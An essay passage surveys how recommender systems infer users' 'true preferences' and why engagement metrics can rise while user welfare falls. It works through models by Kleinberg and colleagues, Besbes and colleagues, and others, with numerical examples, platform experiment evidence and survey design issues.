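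### Three cases

The five senses of "true preference" can imply different preferences in ordinary situations. The table applies them to three people: someone who finishes a bowl of crisps and wishes the host had moved it; Ana, who gives a film 2 stars and a month later gives it 4; and someone whose life has changed so much that their old viewing history no longer fits.

| Sense | The bowl of crisps | The film rated 2, then 4 | The changed life |
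|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | More crisps | Depends on whether Ana watches it again | Mostly the old tastes, until new choices outnumber old ones |
| Stated | Fewer crisps | 2 stars, then 4 stars | Whatever the person says now |
| Reflective | Fewer crisps, if the wish survives some thought | The rating Ana stands by after comparing the two | The tastes the person now identifies with |
| Idealised | Unknown; perhaps a small bowl | The rating Ana would give with full attention and a clear memory | What the person would want knowing how the new life will turn out |
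| Constructed | Depends on where the bowl is | No settled rating exists | Partly formed by the choices the person is making now |

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask whether a host whose guest has eaten a bowl of crisps should conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl. Their answer is "possibly", because the eating looks the same whether the guest wants more or hopes the host won't refill it. If the bowl had held salad, most guests would be happy with a refill. Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, and treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, so siding with the thoughtful self is a modelling choice.

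Reflection doesn't always favour restraint, either. Harsanyi discusses an addict who decides after careful thought to quit but usually gives in. If the addict also seeks medical help, Harsanyi takes quitting to be the real preference. But if an addict considers the facts just as carefully and decides to carry on, he thinks we have to accept that too. He applies the same rule to dying patients. Most would presumably keep taking their painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones because he wanted to think clearly. For a recommender, this means that a time limit a user sets on an app is some evidence that they want to use it less, but long sessions alone don't show that anything is wrong.

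Ana's two ratings have at least three explanations. She may have a steady opinion and have reported it carelessly, as the magic-barrier model assumes. Her taste may have changed. Or she may have no settled opinion and make one up each time, in which case the average of 3 stars doesn't describe any opinion she holds. Two ratings can't separate these explanations, but more could. If Ana rated the film every month, careless reporting would scatter her ratings around a constant level (2, 4, 3, 2, 4), while a change of taste would tend to move them in one direction (2, 2, 3, 4, 4). If she made up an opinion each time, her ratings would depend on the circumstances, for instance rising whenever she had just rated a worse film. These patterns overlap in practice, and the last two can occur together. Still, a researcher who treats all the variation as noise rules out changing taste and made-up opinions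 without testing for either.

A user whose life has changed is a different case, because the old records contain no error. Suppose a chef rated 100 cookery programmes a year for eight years, then retrained as a teacher and rated 100 programmes about other subjects. The cookery ratings were accurate when the chef gave them, and they still make up 800 of the 900 records.

Rakova and Chowdhury build their case for new metrics on changes like this. They call preferences and identity "mutable", a programming term for an object that a program can modify after creating it. Their main evidence is a survey by Oliver Haimson and colleagues of 283 transgender people who had transitioned while active on Facebook, which identified the kinds of old data that cause trouble for someone leaving a past identity behind. Gender transition is rarely linear and can include pauses and reversals, so a system that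 waited for a clean break in the data might never find one. Rakova and Chowdhury count divorce and career change as identity transitions too. They note that nobody can "unclick a link or unwatch a movie", and they favour designs that allow some intentional forgetting.

They also argue that identity can change because it is socially constructed and so could have been constructed differently. This argument is weaker than the survey. A person's native language could have been different, but that doesn't make it easy to change now. Finding out how easily a particular preference changes requires data collected over time.

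If a user's preferences change, an evaluator has to decide which ones count. Harsanyi holds that how well someone's life is going depends on the informed preferences they have now, not on past or future ones. That works for the chef who became a teacher, but it is less satisfactory if the system being evaluated helped to produce the present preference.

### Three readings of one phrase

Rakova and Chowdhury want metrics that capture the user's true preference "as a function of" the human-algorithm system, meaning the user and the recommender together. The phrase has at least three readings, and each requires a different measurement. Here $\mu_t$ is the user's interest at time $t$, $a_t$ is the set of items the system recommends, and $c_t$ is the user's feedback, such as clicks or ratings.

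One possibility is that the preference is fixed and the system only affects what we can learn about it. Feedback then depends on a constant $\mu$, on what the system happened to show, and on noise:

$$c_t = g(\mu, a_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

A metric should measure how far the system's estimate is from $\mu$, after correcting for the items the user never saw, which is the ordinary accuracy problem with better data.

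Another possibility is that the system partly produces the preference. Tomorrow's interest then depends on today's interest, today's recommendations and the user's response to them:

$$\mu_{t+1} = h(\mu_t, a_t, c_t)$$

Here the target moves, and a metric should measure both how much the preference changes and how closely the system follows it.

In the remaining interpretation, the true preference is the one the user would have without the system, written $\mu^0_t$. The quantity of interest is then the gap $\mu_t - \mu^0_t$, which is the system's contribution.

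Suppose careful measurements put Ana's interest in horror films, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.4 in January and 0.6 in June, after the service has recommended many horror films to her. Without the service, her interest in June would have been 0.45. The system's estimate in June is 0.7.

| Reading | Ana's true preference in June | Error of the system's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference, measured with noise | 0.5, the average of the two measurements | 0.20 |
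| Preference partly produced by the system | 0.6, her interest now | 0.10 |
| Preference without the system | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The system looks best on the reading in which it helps to produce the preference. It could even reduce that error to zero without improving its estimate, by recommending horror until Ana's interest reached 0.7. An evaluator who accepts this reading must therefore report how far her interest has moved as well as the error. It has moved by 0.2 since January, but 0.05 of that would have happened anyway. Only the comparison with $\mu^0_t$ isolates the remaining 0.15, which is the system's influence.

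That comparison is hard to make because nobody observes $\mu^0_t$ and "without the system" is vague. Ana would still have friends, advertisements and perhaps a rival service. A recommender that picks items at random could serve as the baseline. It is also doubtful that the preference without the system is the truer one. If the chef first considered teaching because of a recommended documentary, the new interest might not exist without the recommender, but it is no less the chef's own. The gap measures how much the system influenced the preference, but not whether that influence was welcome.

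Rakova and Chowdhury offer support for each reading without choosing between them. They say there is "no way to know the user's true preference" and that they have only a history of ratings, which sounds like a problem of estimation. Their formal model, which they take from Ray Jiang and colleagues, makes the user's interest depend on past recommendations, and they explicitly assume that preferences are not constant. This model fits best with a preference that the system partly produces. They also want systems to inform people's efforts to make sense of themselves without interfering, and the worry about interference makes most sense as a comparison with a world where the system had behaved differently. They say that a full analysis of the barrier to exit would require playing out "scenarios in counterfactual worlds".

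They concede that a user's identity and preferences are "ultimately impossible to quantify". Their project is still coherent, because a proxy can be useful even when its target can't be measured, but nobody can validate a hybrid metric by checking it against the true preference. Their proposed proxy uses changes in ratings over time, the kind of record they criticise as imperfect, so its value depends on what else it can predict or explain.

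### Whether there is anything to uncover

All of this assumes that the user has a preference for the data to reveal or distort. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that we cannot generally assume this. They criticise behavioural welfare economics, which tries to judge how well off people are while accepting that they often choose inconsistently. Its usual method, which they call preference purification, treats the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. They argue that this method models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

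In some experiments, an irrelevant detail changes people's choices. In one, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, but students who had already received the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. In another, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and more of them picked unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. These choices look inconsistent, but we can't tell from them whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, or whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the mistake.

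The central argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that facts and logic must settle the weights. If facts and logic don't settle them, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choice can therefore depend on the display even though his reasoning is perfect, so Joe's inconsistency need not be a mistake that anyone could correct.

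Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify the underlying preference without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health evidently matters more to him than sweets. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answers that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he is looking at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry. In the cafeteria, he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which moment shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on when we ask. The same argument applies to the crisps. The guest really does wish the host had moved the bowl, but formed that wish when full, and it isn't obvious why it should outrank what the guest wanted when hungry.

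Even if the argument is right, some choices are better evidence than others of what a user prefers. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. A user who clicks on a misleading thumbnail and gets a different video from the one they expected has also made a mistake by any account. The objection applies most strongly when the user knows the facts and has to weigh one kind of good against another. Much of the worry about recommenders is about choices of this kind.

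Psychologists add that choices can create preferences. *How actions create – not just reveal – preferences* (Ariely and Norton, 2008) describes an experiment in which people first said whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, and then bid for them. People with higher numbers bid more for the same wine. Their later bids were consistent with the first ones, and they bid more for better bottles, so their taste would have looked stable to an observer. Ariely and Norton call the general process "self-herding", in which people infer from their past choices that they must have liked what they chose, and then choose similarly again. If this is right, a long, consistent viewing history might have started with one accidental click.

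The evidence for lasting effects is mixed. Simon (2008) reported experiments in which people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but the shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. This supports the idea that people construct preferences but counts against those preferences lasting. Chen and Risen also found a serious flaw in fifty years of experiments on how a difficult choice changes later ratings, according to a research abstract quoted by Bownds (2011). Ratings are noisy, so when a person rates two items equally and then picks one, the pick may show which item the person already liked more. The brain-imaging study in that abstract controlled for this and still found that choosing changed preferences.

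Ariely and Norton themselves allow that some "true" enjoyment may survive. Putting a higher price on a wine changed activity in brain regions linked to reward but not in those linked to taste. A recommender could prolong an effect that would otherwise fade. Even if a person's preference shifts for only 15 minutes, the click stays in the log, and the system may keep recommending similar items for months.

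### The charge of paternalism

If behaviour doesn't settle what users want, someone else has to judge, and they may be accused of paternalism. Thoma (2020) notes that economists who took choices at face value could claim some humility about other people's interests. That position is harder to defend when choices depend on context, and an evaluator who tells users they didn't really want the videos they watched has abandoned it.

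Idealised preference is the most exposed to this charge, because nobody can observe what Ana would want with perfect information, so the evaluator has to supply the answer. Harsanyi saw the danger and insisted on "preference autonomy", the principle that a person's own wants must be the final test of what is good for them. But this principle gives little protection when those wants are hypothetical. Reflective preference is less exposed because the user can state it, though someone still has to decide that the considered answer outranks the impulsive one.

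One reply is that influence is unavoidable. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized "nudges", argue that a cafeteria director has to put some food at the front, and may as well choose the arrangement that makes customers better off by their own judgment. Similarly, a recommender has to put some item first. But that doesn't mean its designer knows which choices to encourage. As Infante and colleagues observe, the argument works only if customers have a judgment about their own good that doesn't depend on the display.

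A better reply separates measurement from intervention. Hausman supports using purified preferences to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudges, because they work around people's judgment instead of persuading them. Similarly, an evaluator can report that 30% of users regret their evening sessions without recommending that the service shorten them. Users can then largely decide for themselves what to do about the regret. Rakova and Chowdhury suggest a similar approach, in which people see their own scores and can adjust the system's thresholds. The evaluator still has influence, because choosing to measure regret instead of enjoyment affects what the company will try to improve.

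### Comparing evidence without a single true preference

Defenders of purification have also tried to do without the inner agent. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, uses coherence instead. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, knows that the choice is his, and intends to take the cake. These attitudes are not coherent. Beck defines Joe's purified preferences as those of a version of Joe whose attitudes are coherent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. Replacing his intention to eat cake with an intention to eat fruit would make his attitudes coherent.

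Beck acknowledges that Joe could become just as coherent by giving up the intention to stay healthy. To break the tie, Beck appeals to the common belief that health is usually good for people. This reintroduces an outside judgment, though a modest one, since Beck uses it only when Joe's own attitudes leave the matter open. Beck also treats preferences as fallible evidence of a person's welfare, not as what welfare consists of. They are good evidence when they concern the person's own welfare, take account of the relevant facts and are free of rational flaws. An evaluator who accepts this can judge one piece of evidence better than another without claiming to have found the preference itself.

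The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a more mechanical way to compare evidence, which Infante and colleagues describe. Count a preference between two items only if it holds however one presents the choice, and leave the rest undecided. For a pair $x$ and $y$, with $D$ for the set of circumstances that shouldn't matter and $c$ for the user's choice,

$$x \succ^{*} y \iff c(\{x,y\},d) = x \ \text{ for every } d \in D$$

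Suppose a service offers Ana three films in pairs and varies which film comes first. She picks the drama over the comedy and the horror film regardless of order, but between those two she picks whichever comes first. The test therefore establishes her preference in only two of the three pairs. An evaluator could penalise a recommender for ranking the comedy above the drama, but not for how it orders the comedy and the horror film. Bernheim and Rangel would also discard choices made when the person's attention was impaired, so a video that played while Ana was asleep would not count.

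Infante and colleagues find the basic rule rather unhelpful because it can leave so much undecided. Under the rule, a compulsion can also count as a preference, since the guest might eat the crisps at any party and regret it every time. Evaluators therefore need to consider choices together with what people say about them later. Infante and colleagues suggest another modest approach, regularisation, which means adjusting inconsistent data to fit a model without claiming that the adjusted version is what the person had in mind. Under this approach, a researcher may enter 3 stars for the film that Ana rated 2 and 4, as long as they don't call it her true opinion.

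Every such comparison depends on deciding which circumstances shouldn't matter. An item's position on the screen clearly shouldn't. Time of day is harder to judge, because it should count when someone wants quiet music at bedtime but not when late-afternoon hunger affects their choice of next week's snack.

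## How engagement can rise while users gain less

Few services run controlled choices like Ana's three pairs of films. Most track engagement instead, reasoning that people stay longer when they like what they find. Kleinberg and colleagues, who posed the bowl-of-crisps problem, built a mathematical model of a single session in which this reasoning can fail badly, even if the company wants only to make its users happy.

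### One session in two phases

In the model, a user looks at a stream of items, such as posts or short videos, one at a time. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and weighs the visit against other uses of the time. Utility here means the reflective self's gain, although that self may not always hold the true preference. Four quantities describe the session:

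- $p$ is the pull of one more item, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. It is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- $q$ is the span of real interest, the probability after each item that the reflective self still has something to gain from another.
- $v$ is the average value of an item while that interest lasts.
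- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.

The first phase lasts as long as the user's real interest does. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$, and so on, so the expected number of items is $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$. Each item brings a net gain of $v - W$. Which self is in control doesn't matter during this phase, because the reflective self would stay too.

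In the second phase, the reflective self has lost interest and would leave, but it can do so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The user therefore sees at least one extra item with probability $p$, at least two with probability $p^2$, and so on, for an average of $p/(1-p)$ extra items. Each extra item brings no value and leaves the user worse off by $W$.

Adding the phases gives the expected utility $S$ and the expected session length $T$:

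$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Both formulas apply only when a visit's expected utility is at least zero. Otherwise, the user's reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table sets $W = 1$ and $v = 2$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
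| Strongest pull the user will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| No pull, longer real interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Raising the pull from 0 to 0.8 nearly doubles session length but cuts utility by four fifths. One of the last two rows is the best case for the user and the other is the worst, but both have the same session length, so no amount of data on session length could tell them apart.

Proposition 3.1 in the article generalises the third row. If a service can change only the pull of its content, the level of pull that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero utility. This is because session length rises with $p$ as long as the user visits, and the user visits until utility falls to zero. With any more pull, the user quits, so the company sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to an addict going "cold turkey".

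### Why good intentions are not enough

Kleinberg and colleagues leave profit out of their model to show that such outcomes would occur even without advertising revenue, which people often blame for them. The company observes $T$ but not $S$, and it has a sensible reason for trusting $T$. If users had no impulsive self, $p$ would be zero, and a longer span of interest would raise both session length and utility. A company that believes its users are like this will run an A/B test, see sessions grow from 5 items to 9, and adopt the new version for its users' sake. An independent browser extension that reordered the feed for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if it learned only from engagement.

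Other behaviour, such as whether users keep visiting, can reveal more. Suppose Ana's time is worth 1 per item and Ben's is worth 1.2. With no pull and $q = 0.8$, they look at 5 items each, or 10 in total. When the pull rises to 0.8, Ana stays for 9 items. Ben's expected utility would be 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, so he stops visiting. The average session among visitors has risen from 5 items to 9, while total use has fallen from 10 to 9. A company that counts its users as well as their minutes has some warning, but it comes late. At lower levels of pull, both measures would look healthy because Ben still visits, even though he gains less.

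A suggested break is another test. Kleinberg and colleagues model it as an item with little pull and little value that leaves the user's interest intact. They also prove that a random mix of content behaves like a single type of content whose parameters are the weighted averages of the mix. Suppose one item in ten becomes a break with $p = 0$, $v = 0$ and $q = 1$. For the strong-pull content in the table, utility rises from 1 to about 1.9, and sessions shorten from 9 items to 8.1. For the content with no pull, utility falls from 5 to 4.4, because the break only wastes time. If many users leave as soon as a break appears, the company can infer that they were staying on impulse.

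Interface tests have the same weakness as content tests. A page with more thumbnails gives the reflective self a better choice but also gives the impulsive self more chances to act. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of triggering an impulsive click, five of them have a 67% chance of triggering at least one. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the number of options that maximised engagement tended to be higher than the number best for the user, although they also constructed a case where it was lower.

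### Salad and junk food

A company can change $p$, $q$ and $v$ only indirectly, by choosing features of the content such as topic or length. Each choice produces a combination of the three values, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable combinations the content manifold. Whether engagement is a good guide depends on the shape of this set.

Pull and value may rise together, since a funny video can appeal to both selves. Let $W = 1$, $q = 0.8$ and $v = 2 + 0.8p$. Utility starts at 5 with no pull and rises to a maximum of 6 at $p = 0.5$, where the session lasts 6 items. Up to that point, a company that maximises engagement also helps its users. If it increases pull further, sessions lengthen to 13.6 items at $p \approx 0.9$, where utility has fallen to zero. The most useful content in this example has some pull, so banning all pull would also harm users.

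Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the most useful content, it has either more pull, or both a longer span of interest and a lower value per item. The second case can arise even if users never act on impulse. Suppose a platform replaces a single clear video on fixing a tap with a long series, which raises $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers $v$ from 2 to 1.2. Even with no pull at all, the user stays longer to finish the job, so the session doubles from 5 items to 10 while utility drops from 5 to 2.

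They also give conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless. If no content has a pull above $a$, and every item's average value lies within $b$ of some figure $v_0$, then the utility lost by choosing the most engaging content is at most

$$2b\,E[T^*] + \frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}$$

where $T^*$ is the session length under the most useful content. With $a = b = 0.05$, $v_0 = 2$ and a best session of 5 items, the loss is at most about 0.6, compared with a utility of roughly 5. Kleinberg and colleagues call such content salad-like, as opposed to junk food. The difficulty is that a company cannot see $a$ and $b$ in its engagement data, so it has to establish by other means which kind of content it has.

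### When a choice counts the same however much it matters

Engagement can also mislead when users always pick the best option available to them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models such users. In each round, a service shows a user two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have the same moderate value for everyone. Niche items have high value for a small share of users and slightly negative value for the rest, averaging zero across all users. At the start, the service doesn't know which users like niche items.

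If fans of niche items are rare enough, the way to maximise engagement is never to show those items. If a popular item is worth 1, a user offered two of them takes one about 84% of the time. Serving a fan perfectly would raise that to almost 100%, but only for that fan, and finding the fan means showing everybody else something they don't want. Utility, unlike engagement, has no ceiling. If one user in a thousand is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that user in the model, but choosing it still counts as only one choice when measuring engagement.

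Besbes and colleagues propose a policy called PEAR, which starts by showing one popular and one niche item. It continues this trial while the user's choices suggest they are a fan of niche items, and otherwise switches to two popular items. When such fans are very rare, the trial ends after one round in which the user doesn't choose the niche item. PEAR loses little engagement because it always shows a popular item. Even a user who dislikes niche items chooses an item about 76% of the time during the trial.

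The result depends on how much weight the service gives to future rounds. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, PEAR has 0.12% less engagement and 53.4% more utility than the popular-only policy. A service that counts only the current round would lose 10.6% of its engagement. As the weight on future rounds increases, PEAR's utility approaches that of an oracle given every user's taste from the start, so PEAR recovers nearly all the lost utility without measuring it.

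The 53.4% is an average, and almost all of the gain goes to the few fans. It depends on assuming that their enjoyment grows in proportion to their rarity and can be added to everyone else's on one scale. The typical user gains nothing from PEAR and loses slightly in the first round. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a less extreme spread of tastes, using a simpler policy that does not need to know that spread in advance. When few users liked niche items, they again found that a patient service raised average utility substantially with almost no loss of engagement. Their model leaves out satiation and inconsistent preferences, so it does not show how the policy would work on content that users find hard to resist.

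### A structural mismatch

In these models, the gap between engagement and utility depends on the content and on how much tastes vary. Lerman (2026) makes a broader claim in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, defining functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise and the human goals that the predictions are supposed to serve. The mismatch is neither a malfunction nor a sign of bad intent, because the system is working as designed.

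Lerman gives three reasons why engagement can rise while users gain less. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments, so an algorithm trained on behaviour learns those reactions best. The algorithm's choices then shape the behaviour it next learns from. Across millions of people, these effects add up to outcomes that nobody chose. Lerman's clearest evidence for the last two mechanisms is the MusicLab experiment of 2006, in which participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs took most of the downloads, but the most popular songs varied widely between identical groups. A song's quality, measured in a group that saw no rankings, poorly predicted its success.

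Better prediction therefore doesn't help. An algorithm that forecast session length perfectly would find the zero-utility point in Kleinberg and colleagues' model sooner. Lerman also says that more behavioural data won't close the gap. This is right for more data of the same kind, but too strong as a general rule, because data on how many people stop visiting and how users respond to breaks are also behavioural and could help. Lerman offers a framework but no new experiment, and extends it to political polarisation and adolescent mental health, while acknowledging that the causal effect of social media on both is still disputed.

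### The evidence for engagement

The people who build ranking systems have a serious defence. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, writes that companies care about engagement mainly as a means to retention, which is whether users keep coming back over months and years. They would choose retention over engagement. This matters because the decision to return is closer to the reflective self's judgment than the decision to watch one more clip.

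Experiments support the link between engagement ranking and how much people use a platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on mostly chronological feeds, and those users spent less time on the service and were less likely to return. In a published three-month experiment in 2020, such feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the workshop report, said in Tech Policy Press's *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that engagement ranking is "not universally bad for users".

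Part of the advantage in this comparison may come from the many adjustments for quality that the companies' normal feeds also contain. Facebook tested their effect by removing some of them, notably those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had passed that of the comparison group. Both results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a short test can favour the worse version, although the Facebook group became less active gradually rather than leaving suddenly.

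How well engagement reflects what users gain depends on the signal and the type of content. The workshop participants found that active signals, such as writing a long comment or saving an item for later, predicted retention better than passive ones. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time, which reduced clicks at first but increased long-term retention. Cunningham adds that engagement works for content whose quality is obvious at once, such as jokes and pictures, but fails for factual claims, which users can't check on sight. He observes that if shops sold apples only by appearance, we would get beautiful apples with little taste. Obvious quality isn't sufficient, though, since people know how crisps taste and still eat more than they want.

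Engagement and fit can also improve together. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) and *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) both use data from Netflix, where the default alternative to a personal recommendation is often a popular title. In the 2026 paper's model, better recommendations raise engagement by sending people to the title that suits them best instead of the popular one. But some of the extra viewers in the model would otherwise have watched nothing, because even their best title was no more attractive than their other plans until the service recommended it. They are better off if the recommendation saved them a search, but may not be if it merely nudged them. The 2025 paper says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but it makes no precise welfare claim because different mechanisms could explain the same choices.

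Retention is also a limited measure of how much users gain. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who returns expects a utility of at least zero, which rules out the very worst content but doesn't distinguish a utility of 1 from a utility of 10. Even this lower bound holds only if the user's reflective self decides on the visit, and a clip that a friend embeds in a message can start a session before the user has made that decision.

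### How much rests on the assumptions

In the model, users leave suddenly only if they know what a visit will be worth to them. With $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$, a session lasts 14 items and has a utility of −4. A user who expects a pull of only 0.8 would keep visiting and lose 4 each time, while engagement kept rising. People may learn from this, but until they do, the harm is not visible in session length or retention.

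The choice of the reflective self as judge matters just as much, because the model gives the impulsive self's enjoyment a value of zero. If each extra item in the second phase instead gave pleasure worth 0.5, the strong-pull session in the table would have a utility of 3 instead of 1. If the pleasure were worth 1, the same as the user's other plans, the loss would disappear. Concluding that users are worse off therefore requires evidence that they value those extra minutes less than whatever they gave up.

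Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that items are independent of one another and that the service doesn't adjust to the user during a session. They describe both as simplifications. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) assumes instead that users lose interest as they keep consuming, since otherwise good recommendations would make engagement grow forever. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a version in which each item's value shrinks steadily during the session. The user then plans to leave earlier as the pull increases, so session length rises in stretches broken by sudden drops. Engagement and utility can still move in opposite directions in this version.

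*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a service that adapts to its users. A user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, the impulsive self determines how long the user spends on it, and the algorithm learns from what the user starts. If a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes on average and a rewarding one for four, the user has to refuse the tempting item more than 60% of the time before the algorithm gains by offering the rewarding one instead. Each refusal gives up some immediate reward, so only users who look far enough ahead find it worthwhile. The rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes it much easier for users to steer the algorithm.

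A model can separate behaviour from benefit without assuming two selves. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each item two attributes for each user: enrichment, which is what the user wants to get out of it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two. This model concerns which item a person chooses, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues' concerns how long the person stays.

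### When a recommender should hold back

If users choose items for temptation as well as enrichment, recommending the most enriching item can fail. *Recommendation and Temptation* gives the example of one of its authors, who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

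The best recommendation therefore depends on the alternative. Suppose Ana gives enrichment and temptation equal weight, and her options have these scores.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Ana's choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Thriller | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 5.0 |

If Ana would otherwise be scrolling, the service should recommend the thriller. If it recommended the documentary, she would choose the other app and get an enrichment of 1 instead of 5. If she would otherwise be studying, which has an enrichment of 9, the thriller would draw her away from it, so the service should recommend nothing, or at least nothing tempting. Anwar and colleagues prove that a service with full knowledge of the user does best by choosing, in each round, the item that maximises the enrichment the user can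 expect to consume. In simulations and on MovieLens data, their method did better than recommending by past choices or by enrichment alone.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) gives two rules for when a service should hold back from recommending a place to go. The paper defines net utility as the benefit of the activity minus the burden of travel, which the user bears even if the visit disappoints. Under the first rule, the service recommends a place only if the probability that its net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold. Under the second, it recommends a place only if the user's expected regret, the shortfall from the best available option, is small enough.

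Suppose a fashionable restaurant across town has an expected benefit of 3 and a travel cost of 2, while a nearby café has an expected benefit of 2 and a travel cost of 0.5. A recommender that ranks by expected benefit picks the restaurant. If uncertainty about net utility is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 for the restaurant and 1 for the café, the restaurant has a 69% chance of being worth the trip and the café has a 93% chance. A threshold of 70% would therefore remove the restaurant. The regret rule would also remove it if the tolerance were below 0.5, because the café's expected net utility is 0.5 higher.

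A rule that is too strict also harms users, because a service that never recommends anything leaves them with what they would have found alone. Uğurel and Yabe prove that the best threshold lies between the extremes if ordinary recommendations are better than none and the uncertainty is normally distributed.

They tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers in an artificial city. They trained the recommender on the first 59 days and used the 60th as the test.

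| Policy | Average net utility | Travellers worse off than without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 39.7% |
| Probability rule, 60% threshold | 0.231 | 32.2% |
| Regret rule | 0.242 | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% |

The ordinary recommender raised the average slightly but harmed almost as many travellers as it helped. The regret rule cut the share harmed by about a fifth and closed about half of the gap to perfect knowledge. These effects follow from the article's tables and are smaller than its text claims. Even a recommender with perfect knowledge of preferences left more than a quarter of travellers worse off, partly because it did not account for the traffic its advice could cause.

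The travellers' psychology and the city are both invented, so the percentages don't transfer to a real service. The simulation also gives the recommender a satisfaction score after each trip the traveller took on its advice, which most engagement logs don't include.

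## Asking users what they want

Engagement logs lack satisfaction scores, and the simplest way to get them is to ask users. In *Behaviorism is not enough* (2016), Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen argued that recommenders should use what users say as well as what they do. Platforms and researchers now ask people after they have used a service, before they choose an item, and while they are browsing. The answers are stated preferences, which are evidence of what a person wants but can be wrong. People skip questions, give answers that flatter them, or repeat a number they have just seen. Each question also takes some of their attention.

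### Surveys after use

A company can ask about a single item ("Was this video worth your time?") or about the whole service over the past day or week. Cunningham and colleagues think that using item-level questions more widely is one of the most promising ways to improve ranking. Companies usually ask these questions after a random sample of items, whereas likes and comments come mostly from a minority of very active users. Asking can also show why someone reacted to an item. A person who likes a photo of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

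Survey results depend heavily on wording. Platform staff told the workshop that asking users whether a post angers them often gets a different answer from asking whether it would anger other people. Users also tend to give 4s and 5s on five-point scales, partly because being worth someone's time is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale on which four of the five options were favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose wording that suits it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

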